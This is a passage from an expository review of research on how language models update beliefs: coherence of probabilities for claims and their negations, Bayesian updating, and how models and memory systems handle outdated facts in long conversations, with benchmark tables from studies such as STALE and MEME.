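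Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested models on premises that do contradict the real world. They asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.4 graded the answers on whether they supported each causal link, stayed true to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.3. These are grades for long explanations, so they can't be compared with Yamin and colleagues' percentages of correct answers.

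Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60, and an answer could have more than one. "Premise drift" means the answer departed from the premise, for example by reverting to real-world facts. A "causal gap" means it left out a step or made an unsupported link.

| Share of weak answers with each fault | Premise drift | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
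| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 61.9% |

Even in their weak answers, these models usually kept to the premise. They more often failed to explain how one consequence led to the next. This suggests that old beliefs were not the main obstacle, because if they had been, premise drift should have been the most common fault.

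## Whether negations and probabilities move with the stated fact

A model can keep to a premise and still misjudge how likely its consequences are. Asking for probabilities reveals such errors, which one-word answers hide. It also lets a researcher check whether the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.

The model in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.95 that Dana lives in Portland and 0.40 that she doesn't, for a total of 1.35 instead of 1. To know whether the message about the move caused the excess, a researcher would need the model's answers from before the message. Earlier answers of 0.05 and 0.95 would mean the message created the whole excess, while 0.40 and 0.95 would mean the model was already just as incoherent. Most studies measure either a model's coherence without new information or the quality of its update, but not both. Imel and Qi (2026),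 in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, come closest to measuring a claim and its complement before and after the same evidence, but they used models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

### Coherence before any news

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 claims of uncertain truth, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. For each claim, they added its complement, a more specific version, and a more general version. They put each statement in a separate prompt, asked seven models, most from 2024, how likely it was, and averaged five answers.

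GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its complement should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by more than 10 points in 59% of cases and by more than 15 points in 46%. Llama 3 8B's sum was off by more than 10 points in 94% of cases. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference on average. When a condition was added to a claim, GPT-4o rated the new claim as less likely than the original only 66% of the time, although adding a condition can never make a claim more likely. Some of those failures may be ties, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as errors and models tend to answer in round numbers.

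Newer models do better on plain logic. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions. One family gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Its contrapositive version replaces the rule with the equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Other versions ask whether the ground is not wet, or whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A model passes a family only if it gets all five right.

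| % correct | Base question | One negation | Double negation | Contrapositive | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 96.9 |

(The three middle columns require the model to get the base question right as well.)

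If GPT-5.4-mini made random errors at the same rate as on base questions, it would pass about 95% of the families, so the rewording must have caused most of its failures. Single negation, the rewording closest to a complement, caused few of them. The contrapositive caused the most, but it also requires an extra inference, so errors there may come from weak reasoning rather than conflicting beliefs.

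High reasoning effort did not change GPT-5.4's overall score. Its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250. If any of those questions depended on inferring "some A are B" from "all A are B", that answer was defensible, because in modern logic "all A are B" can be true even when no A exists.

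Wording can also mislead a model without any failure of logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that questions such as "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses the more neutral "Is it false that…?" instead. Frontier models seem stable when the wording stays the same. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that they rarely contradicted themselves when a question was repeated, though models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did.

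### Bayes' theorem in odds form

A coherent starting point does not guarantee a coherent update. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared each model's updates with the updates that its own probabilities called for. In one of their examples, a speaker discussing literature says "My favourite author is", and the model assigns probabilities to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." Write c₁ for Austen, c₂ for Shakespeare and x for the evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives

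P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x) = [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits Austen than Shakespeare. Using odds between two authors avoids having to list every other author.

1. Before the evidence, the model gives Austen a probability of 0.02 and Shakespeare 0.06, so the odds are 1 to 3.
2. It gives the evidence sentence a probability of 0.0008 after a statement that the favorite author is Austen, and 0.0002 after the same statement about Shakespeare. The likelihood ratio is 4.
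3. The new odds should therefore be 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3.
4. When the model actually reads the evidence first, it gives Austen 0.04 and Shakespeare 0.06, so the odds are 2 to 3.

The odds doubled when they should have quadrupled. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the observed update is 1 and the expected update is 2.

Imran and colleagues calculated the expected and observed updates for 6,460 combinations of rival claims, evidence and conversation history. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two. A model whose updates were always half the right size would still score a perfect 1, so they also report the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones. The slope would be 0.5 for that model and 1 for an ideal reasoner.

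| Model | Parameters | BCC | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.03 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models updated more coherently, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters across all the models tested. Every model also updated too little, but the slopes probably make the shortfall look larger than it is, because random scatter flattens a fitted line. If the slope comes from an ordinary regression, dividing it by the BCC removes that effect, and the spread of the Qwen model's updates is then about 65% of what it should have been.

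These models had no chat training, and the largest had fewer than 15 billion parameters. The method also compares only rival claims. The odds between Austen and Shakespeare could shift correctly even if the model's probability for "Jane Austen is not my favourite author" did not change.

### When more evidence makes the answer worse

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 767 patient records. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, such as glucose level and number of pregnancies, and asked it to answer T or F on whether the patient would count as diabetic. They measured the model's degree of belief by the relative probabilities of the two letters. They then revealed the remaining measurements in a second turn and asked again. They also elicited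 the model's estimates of how likely those measurements were for a patient with diabetes and for one without, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what its updated degree of belief should have been.

The mean squared difference between the actual and calculated answers was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. These values correspond to typical gaps of roughly 25 to 50 percentage points. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the patient's real diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information.

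Part of the gap may come from errors in the calculated answers, since it is hard to estimate how likely a particular set of blood pressure and weight readings is. But the same six models' calculated answers predicted the diagnosis better than their direct answers did. The models' separate judgments evidently contained useful information that they did not use when they answered directly. This favors the view that models can make the separate judgments an update requires but fail to combine them.

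In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about how likely future events were, then had them bet on the same events at given market prices. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated belief favored, and the GPT models mostly bet on the other side. Most of the models bet sensibly on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so perfectly, so they understood the task.

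The model may have changed sides between the first question and the bet because the betting prompt told it to form a fresh estimate and let it reason first, whereas one of the two belief measures allowed only a single letter. This is a likelier explanation than the market's probability, which the betting prompt gave and the first question did not. A sensible forecaster might move toward the market's probability, but that would not justify changing sides. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely, sees a price of 45% and moves to 52% should still bet on the event. The directions of the bets also correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90 across two different payoff rules, which suggests that the model had a fairly stable estimate that the earlier question failed to elicit.

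### The direction and size of updates

On average, the models in Jhang's experiment changed their answers in the expected direction, but they often failed to do so after individual sentences. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its number the right way after 83% of the new sentences, moved it the wrong way after 9%, and left it unchanged after the rest. Qwen3-8B moved the right way after 66% and the wrong way after 15%. For OLMo-2 7B, these figures were 55% and 16%.

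Some probabilities failed to update because they had no room to move. A model that already gives a 100% probability that it has rained cannot raise it after learning about the puddles. When Jhang asked for a single probability, between a quarter and two-fifths of the answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, so he also asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and took their weighted average.

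| | Answers near 0% or 100%, one estimate | Same, five estimates | Average movement, one estimate | Same, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for several estimates made fewer answers stay the same, but in the small models many of them then moved in the wrong direction. After sentences that should have raised the probability, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that didn't move fell from 23% to 5%, but the share that moved in the wrong direction rose from 14% to 34%. GPT-6.1 Sol got only slightly worse by comparison. The human annotators had marked only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so their labels can't show whether a movement of 25 points was too large or too small.

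### Whether the measures measure the same thing

Measured belief change can depend on how the model is asked, which is awkward for this whole line of research. In Jhang's table, OLMo-2's beliefs moved by either 20.0 or 6.3 points after it read the same sentences, depending on how he asked. Pal and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, the rank correlation between confidence and keeping its answer was 0.64 when they measured confidence by asking the question 100 times, and −0.89 when they used the probabilities of the letters T and F.

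Such disagreements can arise partly because a yes/no answer shows only which side of a threshold a model is on. A model that gave a probability of 0.95 that Dana lives in Portland and 0.40 that Dana does not could answer "yes" and "no" and pass a test like Gu and Chen's single negation, even though those probabilities are inconsistent. Raw token probabilities can also mislead, because they depend on wording as well as on the truth of the claim. The probabilities of writing "Dana lives in Portland" and "Dana does not live in Portland" need not add up to 1, since the model could write something else. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not match the beliefs a model acts on.

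*Are language models rational?* (2024) takes the objection further and questions whether anyone can demand coherent degrees of belief from a model when it is unclear what those would be. *BASIL* (2025) avoids the problem by using "belief" only for the probabilities a model reports, without assuming that they correspond to an internal state. This definition is enough for a user who relies on those reports, because an assistant that gives incompatible probabilities for Dana's address is unreliable whatever it believes internally.

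The objection is therefore strongest against comparisons between different measures, such as a one-letter answer and a bet. It weakens Freedman and Toni's result much less, because they compare one stated probability with another. When they instead averaged over the numbers GPT-4o was most likely to write, the probabilities of a claim and its complement still added up to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 58% of cases. The measures may also agree more closely as models improve. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the beliefs behind a model's decisions, especially in highly capable models.

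Even if the measures agreed, the model's beliefs could still be incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, and a model could place bets that match both 0.95 and 0.40.

### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared stated probabilities with one another in seven current models. He used the law of total probability,

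P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X|z)

where the sum runs over every possible state z of something the model has not been told. The law has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, but it applies at a single moment. It requires a model's present answer to equal the average of the answers it would give after learning each possible value of z, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is.

In one item, several invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each was right in the past. The hidden fact is whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. Given the records, the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a probability of 0.114 of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

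0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. To get the conditional ones, he told the model that a completely reliable check had shown the Gazette to be careful or, in other conversations, careless. Each conditional answer is therefore an update on a single fact given in context, with no stored belief about the plant to interfere.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points from the average implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. The other five models were less coherent. Potash mostly reports gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.80 is about 20. On the hardest items, which described the sources only in words such as "usually" and involved a claim with several linked parts,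 the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Asking some of the questions in three wordings showed how much of each model's gap was noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps largely averaged out across the wordings, but Gemini's did not, so asking Gemini again would not have removed them. In every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. Combining the models' separate judgments for them helped in the diabetes experiment, but here the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

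Potash also checked whether probabilities that should add up to 1 did so, including those for a claim and its complement. The median deviation was 0.02 or less for every model. This is far better than the results for Freedman and Toni's models, but Potash's prompts often included numbers from which a model could calculate the answer, and a median can hide a minority of large errors. Potash checked the probabilities only after the models had read the records, so the results don't show whether reading the records made the probabilities more or less consistent.

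### As the conversation grows

Facts usually arrive one at a time over a conversation, which gives a model more chances to go wrong. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models played a guessing game based on Twenty Questions. Without a chain of thought, their probabilities were far from the Bayesian ones after only a few answers, and they ended up giving the right solution a probability more than 30 points below an ideal player's. With reasoning turned on, all three models tested came much closer, and Gemma 4 31B updated mostly consistently for up to ten answers. Longer reasoning may add little, since Potash found that a model's answers were no more coherent with the wording that made it reason more than with the others.

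Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found that GPT-4o, when playing Twenty Questions, regularly proposed solutions that contradicted answers it had already received, and did so more often as the game went on. They had the model check each candidate against every earlier answer in turn, and discarded those that failed. Combined with a better way of choosing questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points across the models they tried. The model could evidently recognize a conflict when asked about a single earlier answer, even though it had overlooked that conflict when guessing. We would expect this if models can work out what a fact implies but often fail to use it.

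*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the BCC to games with hidden information. In early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal activity followed Bayesian updating substantially more closely than their stated beliefs did, but the internal updates also got worse as the games continued. Some apparent failures to update may therefore be failures to report the update, though less so in long interactions.

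To measure consistency separately from problem-solving ability, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option is correct. They then tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the context grew. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. This limits what can be inferred from Imran and colleagues' finding about size. A bigger model may respond to evidence in a more orderly way without being more likely to keep the same answer as the conversation continues.

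### A claim and its complement on both sides of the news

None of these studies asks a model for its own probabilities for a claim and its negation, supplies one new fact, asks for both again and reports how their sum changed. Imel and Qi's design includes most of what this test needs. They simulated groups of twelve agents, all played by Qwen3-4B, that exchanged probabilities for claims about an invented campus. They then took 2,304 situations from the simulation and asked about each in four ways, using the claim or its negation, with or without the text of an official source. For the negation, they replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, so that both versions contained the same information.

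The paired answers added up to 1.18 on average. Imel and Qi define two quantities for this experiment, the error in the total without the source and the gain in accuracy with it, but neither measures whether the source improved or worsened the total. The prompt also set the agent's starting probability, so the experiment tests how a model updates a belief it has been assigned.

The errors occurred even without the word "not". In a second experiment with 24 simple situations, Imel and Qi described both possibilities positively, for example "the token is red" and "the token is blue" where no other color was possible. Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B all failed, with errors two to ten times as large as the effect of rephrasing a claim without changing its meaning. The errors also carried over into later answers when the models' outputs became inputs to the next round. After five rounds,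 two groups of agents that started as exact mirror images no longer mirrored each other.

Averaging the answer for a claim with 1 minus the answer for its complement easily makes the two probabilities sum to 1. For Dana, this gives (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775 for Portland and 0.225 for anywhere else. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that always answered 0.5 would also be coherent. By the last round, the averaged answers beat the better of the two original wordings in only one of the three models.

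The full before-and-after comparison exists for facts added by editing a model's weights. In Hase and colleagues' artificial world, the error in the complement's probability was already large before the edit, and the edit barely changed it. It is unknown whether the same holds for a current model that reads the fact in its prompt. Testing this would take only four questions per fact, plus a paraphrase of each to show how much of any change was noise.

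## Whether an update reaches earlier statements and later actions

Most tests of belief updating state the new fact right before the question. An assistant that has worked for Dana for months rarely gets the new fact so close to the request. The news about Portland may be deep in a long history and may not mention Seattle, and nothing in a request for a commute plan indicates that any news is relevant. Under these conditions, language models often keep using facts that they would call outdated if asked.

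### Old facts in long histories

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested models on 400 scenarios of implicit conflict. In each one, an early message supports some belief b about the user, and a later message m undermines it. For example, a user who bikes to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. If W is general knowledge about the world, the definition requires that

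m, W ⊨ ¬b

which means that the later message and general knowledge together imply that b is false. It also requires that no later message denies b outright, as "I no longer bike to work" would.

Half of the scenarios contain same-attribute conflicts, in which both messages concern the same thing. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. The other half contain propagated conflicts, in which a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as when the broken leg makes it doubtful that the user still commutes by bike.

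Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. They placed the two exchanges in a history of 50 conversations, about 152,000 tokens long on average, and excluded other conversations relevant to either fact. They then asked three questions, each in a separate run so that one answer couldn't influence another.

- Status: Does the user still commute by bike? The model passes if it recognizes that this may no longer be true.
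- Premise: Since the user enjoys the daily bike commute, what scenic route could they take tomorrow? The model passes if it challenges the assumption or brings up the injury.
- Plan: The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there. The model passes only if its suggestion fits the injury.

| % passed (same-attribute / propagated) | Status | Premise | Plan | Overall |
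|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |

In scenarios with same-attribute conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of the status questions correctly, but only 71% of its plans passed. So in at least 21% of these scenarios, it gave the correct status when asked but wrote a plan that failed.

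Part of that gap comes from errors by the language model that graded the plans. When humans regraded a sample, they found that the grader had rejected 7 of the 42 plans they considered acceptable and had passed none that they considered wrong. At that rate, about 85% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for same-attribute conflicts and 66% of its plans for propagated ones were acceptable, close to its status scores of 92% and 69%. Forty-two plans are too few for a precise correction, but the gap between recognizing a change and acting on it may be fairly small for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. The same correction would raise Qwen3.5-27B's score on same-attribute plans only to 47%, well below its status score of 76%.

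STALE includes no direct question, such as whether the user has broken a leg, so a model that fails the status question may have overlooked the message among 152,000 tokens. That would be a failure to find the fact rather than a partial update. A correct status answer is also hard to interpret, because a question containing the word "still" prompts the model to look for a change, while a request for directions does not. The gap between status and plan could therefore arise because models can draw the consequences of a fact but fail to look for it. This explanation fits the gap at least as well as the view that models update only the stated fact.

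On propagated conflicts, GPT-5.4 did better on plans (17%) than on status (9%), which neither view predicts. Some of its plans may have passed by luck, because a model that always suggests a taxi gives suitable advice to someone with a broken leg. Testing the model without the injury in the history would show how often this happens, but Chao and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Attention to the old and new messages

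To see how models handle the two messages internally, Chao and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. For up to 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers of each type, they measured attention from the question to the old and new exchanges, and from the new exchange to the old one. As a baseline, they repeated the measurements with the irrelevant conversations next to each exchange.

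Attention from the question to both relevant exchanges was clearly above the baseline, but attention from the new exchange to the old one stayed close to it. The models therefore showed little sign of revising the old belief as they read the news. Any reconciliation seems to have waited until the question arrived. Correct answers tended to go with a higher value of

r = (attention from question to new exchange) / (attention from question to old exchange)

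particularly in the models' middle layers. Attention to the new exchange was also weaker for propagated conflicts, which the models found harder.

These are correlations in small samples, and attention weights don't fully determine what a model writes. But if the pattern is right, after an assistant reads about Dana's lease in Portland, both the Seattle and Portland addresses remain in its context, and the wording of the next question partly determines which one influences the answer.

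### Notes that the assistant retrieves but doesn't use

Many assistants use a memory system that stores notes about past conversations and retrieves some of them for each question, instead of rereading the whole history. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8% overall.

LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the status and premise questions and 67.8% of the plans. Even when it retrieved the evidence, it failed 56.1% of the status questions, 99.0% of the premise questions and 78.6% of the plans. When the new evidence first arrived, LightMem's search for related notes had found the old note in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

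In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle mentioned setting up utilities in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the system answered that they had moved to Austin, but it gave Seattle advice when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle. For that second request, the old Seattle note ranked first among the retrieved notes, and the best note about Austin ranked tenth. This ranking offers a more ordinary explanation than the idea that models have no single set of beliefs and the two questions called up different ones.

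### How certain the conflicts are

Some of STALE's propagated conflicts are weaker than its definition requires. To generate them, the researchers told a language model that it was an award-winning mystery novelist who planted innocuous clues in casual dialogue. In one example from the paper, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The scorpion is supposed to imply that the user has left Portland, but the user could be visiting Arizona.

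Bayes' theorem gives a better sense of how much the assistant should update. Suppose it is 90% sure that the user still lives in Portland, and that someone who has moved away is 20 times as likely to send such a message as someone who hasn't. The odds that the user still lives there then fall from 9:1 to 9:20, a probability of about 31%, so the assistant should doubt the old address but not discard it.

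The grading allows for this on the status question, where a model passes if it says the old belief may no longer be valid. A confident "yes, still in Portland" would be a mistake even on these numbers. The human reviewers also removed pairs of messages that were only loosely connected. The problem is more serious for plans, because the grader was told to fail generic or vague answers. An assistant that first asked where the user lives now might fail, although that would often be the most sensible reply.

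Politeness may also explain the low scores on premise questions. People in conversation usually go along with what the other person takes for granted, and models trained on human ratings may do the same. A premise can also convey new information. If a user with a broken leg asks for a scenic bike route, the leg may have healed. But the researchers chose each question's date so that the change should still apply, and they phrased the premise questions as coming from a third person who had missed the news. A helpful assistant would tell that person about the injury, so a model that doesn't may have a problem with honesty as well as memory.

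Politeness cannot explain the failures on plans, because those requests contain no false premise. A researcher could separate politeness from failure to notice by telling the models to correct any outdated assumption and checking whether their premise scores rise to match their status scores.

### Stating the rules outright

In STALE, the model has to work out how two facts are connected. Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, removed most of that difficulty by stating the connections in the conversation. They built a graph of facts for each of two domains, a user's personal life and a software project, with arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it. The personal graph has 39 facts and 34 arrows, and the software graph has 51 facts and 27 arrows. The values have invented names, so the model's stored knowledge can neither help nor interfere.

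In one episode, the user says that if their health condition changes, their exercise routine will become yoga twice a week, and that if their exercise routine changes, they will work out at Crysthene Pool. Later the user reports that their tendinitis has cleared up. The model has to follow two arrows to work out where the user now exercises. Write u\* for the new value of the fact that changed and v\* for the correct value of a fact that depends on it. Then

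v\* = f(u\*) if the conversation gives a rule f for the change

v\* = unknown if it gives no rule

Questions of the first kind belong to a task called Cascade, and the others to a task called Absence, in which the model should say it is no longer certain. For example, a user whose commute depended on their address might move to another neighborhood without mentioning the new commute. On both tasks, a model gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change, so a model that never knew the old value can't pass.

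Jung and colleagues tested six memory systems on the benchmark's 100 episodes, each about 35,000 tokens long. The systems ranged from simple keyword search to agents that keep their own files of notes, and all used GPT-4.1-mini. They averaged 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence. They did no better when the answer was one link away than when it was two links away, so a limit on how many links a model can follow doesn't explain the low scores.

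### The full transcript and the relevant facts

A poor memory system could lose the facts before the model saw them, so Jung and colleagues also put full transcripts in the prompt. In a separate test, they supplied only the facts each question required.

| % correct (Cascade / Absence) | Full transcript | Relevant facts only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 / 3 | 74 / 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 / 34 | 84 / 62 |
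| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 93 / 73 |

When given only the relevant facts, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.91 out of 1 across the benchmark's six tasks, which also include recalling and combining facts.

GPT-4.1-mini's Cascade score rises from 3% to 74% when the input contains only the rule and the change instead of the full transcript. Both inputs require the same inference, so a model that couldn't apply a rule to a changed fact would fail with either. The rows for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the best evidence here that models fail mostly because they don't find or use a fact, not because they can't infer.

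However, the comparison changes more than the amount of text. Putting a rule and a change together in a short list makes it nearly explicit that the rule applies to the change, so whoever selected the facts has already made part of the inference. When Jung and colleagues just removed irrelevant conversations for three of the memory systems, Cascade and Absence scores still stayed between 0% and 14%.

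A follow-up test on 20 episodes gives the best evidence of a failure to infer. The researchers reworded the rules to describe only the present arrangement, not what would happen if it changed. This is closer to ordinary conversation, where people seldom add that their commute time will stop being accurate if they move. With only the relevant facts in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's score on Absence fell from 37% to 4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 64% to 20%. Their Cascade scores barely changed. Even without having to search, these models often didn't conclude that an old fact no longer held, which STALE also requires.

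### The effect of asking for the value alone

MEME's standard prompt tells the model to answer with only the value, so it cannot write out a chain of thought. This may have hidden some of what the models could do. On 20 episodes, Jung and colleagues instead told the models to identify any rules, check whether the fact those rules depend on had changed, and then state the current value.

| % correct (Cascade / Absence) | Value alone | Step by step |
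|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity of meaning | 3 / 0 | 34 / 42 |
| Mem0 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 38 |
| Keyword search | 0 / 0 | 16 / 12 |
| Single file of notes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The new prompt most helped the two systems at the top of the table, which had often retrieved the change but still answered with the old value. It did not help the system with a single file of notes. In the episode that the researchers traced, that system had failed to retrieve the change, so it could not use the new fact in its reasoning.

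The standard prompt therefore accounts for a good part of the failures to use a fact, but how much is unclear because the new instructions also gave the model the method for solving the problem. With the similarity search, the new instructions also lowered exact recall of unchanged facts from 95% to 55%. Jung and colleagues didn't try the new prompt on full transcripts, where it might have narrowed the gap between 3% and 74%.

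### A newer model on the same test

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran MEME on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and kept the short-answer prompt. Their version of the easier test supplied the original conversations containing the relevant facts, rather than a list of those facts.

| % correct (Cascade / Absence) | Full transcript | Supporting conversations only |
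|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 / 9 | 2 / 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48 / 24 | 82 / 92 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash got nearly half of the Cascade questions right from the full transcript, about ten times the rate of the models that Jung and colleagues tested. The near-zero scores of those models are therefore not a fixed limit on what language models can do with a long conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose by another 34 points when it was given the supporting conversations and did not have to find them. The Absence scores are harder to compare because Bao and colleagues added an instruction about when a dependent value stops being valid only to the test with the supporting conversations.

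GPT-4o-mini answered only 2% of the Cascade questions correctly, even when it didn't have to search for the relevant facts. It seems to have trouble with the inference, or at least with making it without writing out the steps. In another test, where the instructions explained what kind of change had taken place, it reached 34%. The main obstacle depends on the model, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses more accuracy from searching through a long history than from the inference itself.

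Nobody has published a comparable rerun of STALE, and the newest models tested on it date from March 2026. The improvement on MEME suggests that STALE's scores are also out of date, though perhaps less so for propagated conflicts, where the model has to find the facts and also infer how they are connected.

### Revising the notes when news arrives

A memory system can make a model reconcile old and new facts when it doesn't do so as it reads. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ERASE, a system that revises its stored facts every time a new document comes in. ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document and uses a language model to classify each one as supported, contradicted or unaffected by it. It then marks each contradicted fact as false or rewrites it. For example, given an article about Queen Elizabeth II's death,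 ERASE should rewrite the entry that names her as Scotland's head of state.

ERASE beat ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 points with Llama 3 8B on questions about news and about facts stated directly in a conversation. It had no clear advantage on changes that a conversation only implied. For example, if Bob moves from Microsoft to Google, Jane at Microsoft is no longer his coworker, although nobody says so. After one such change, Mixtral answered 20.1% of the affected questions correctly with ERASE, 20.9% with ordinary retrieval and 43.2% with the whole conversation in its prompt. According to Li and colleagues, ERASE often failed to retrieve all the facts that needed editing. It searched for facts that resembled the new information, so it could miss facts that depended on that information but didn't resemble it.

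Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM, a system that sorts notes into categories such as health, location and transport. When a new conversation arrives, CUPMEM searches the categories mentioned in it and others that the news might affect, so news of a move also brings up notes about commuting. A language model then keeps each old note, replaces it, marks it as outdated or records that the current state is unknown. Outdated notes remain available as history. If a later question is based on an outdated note, the system blocks the assumption.

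With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%.

| % passed (same-attribute / propagated) | Status | Premise | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 |

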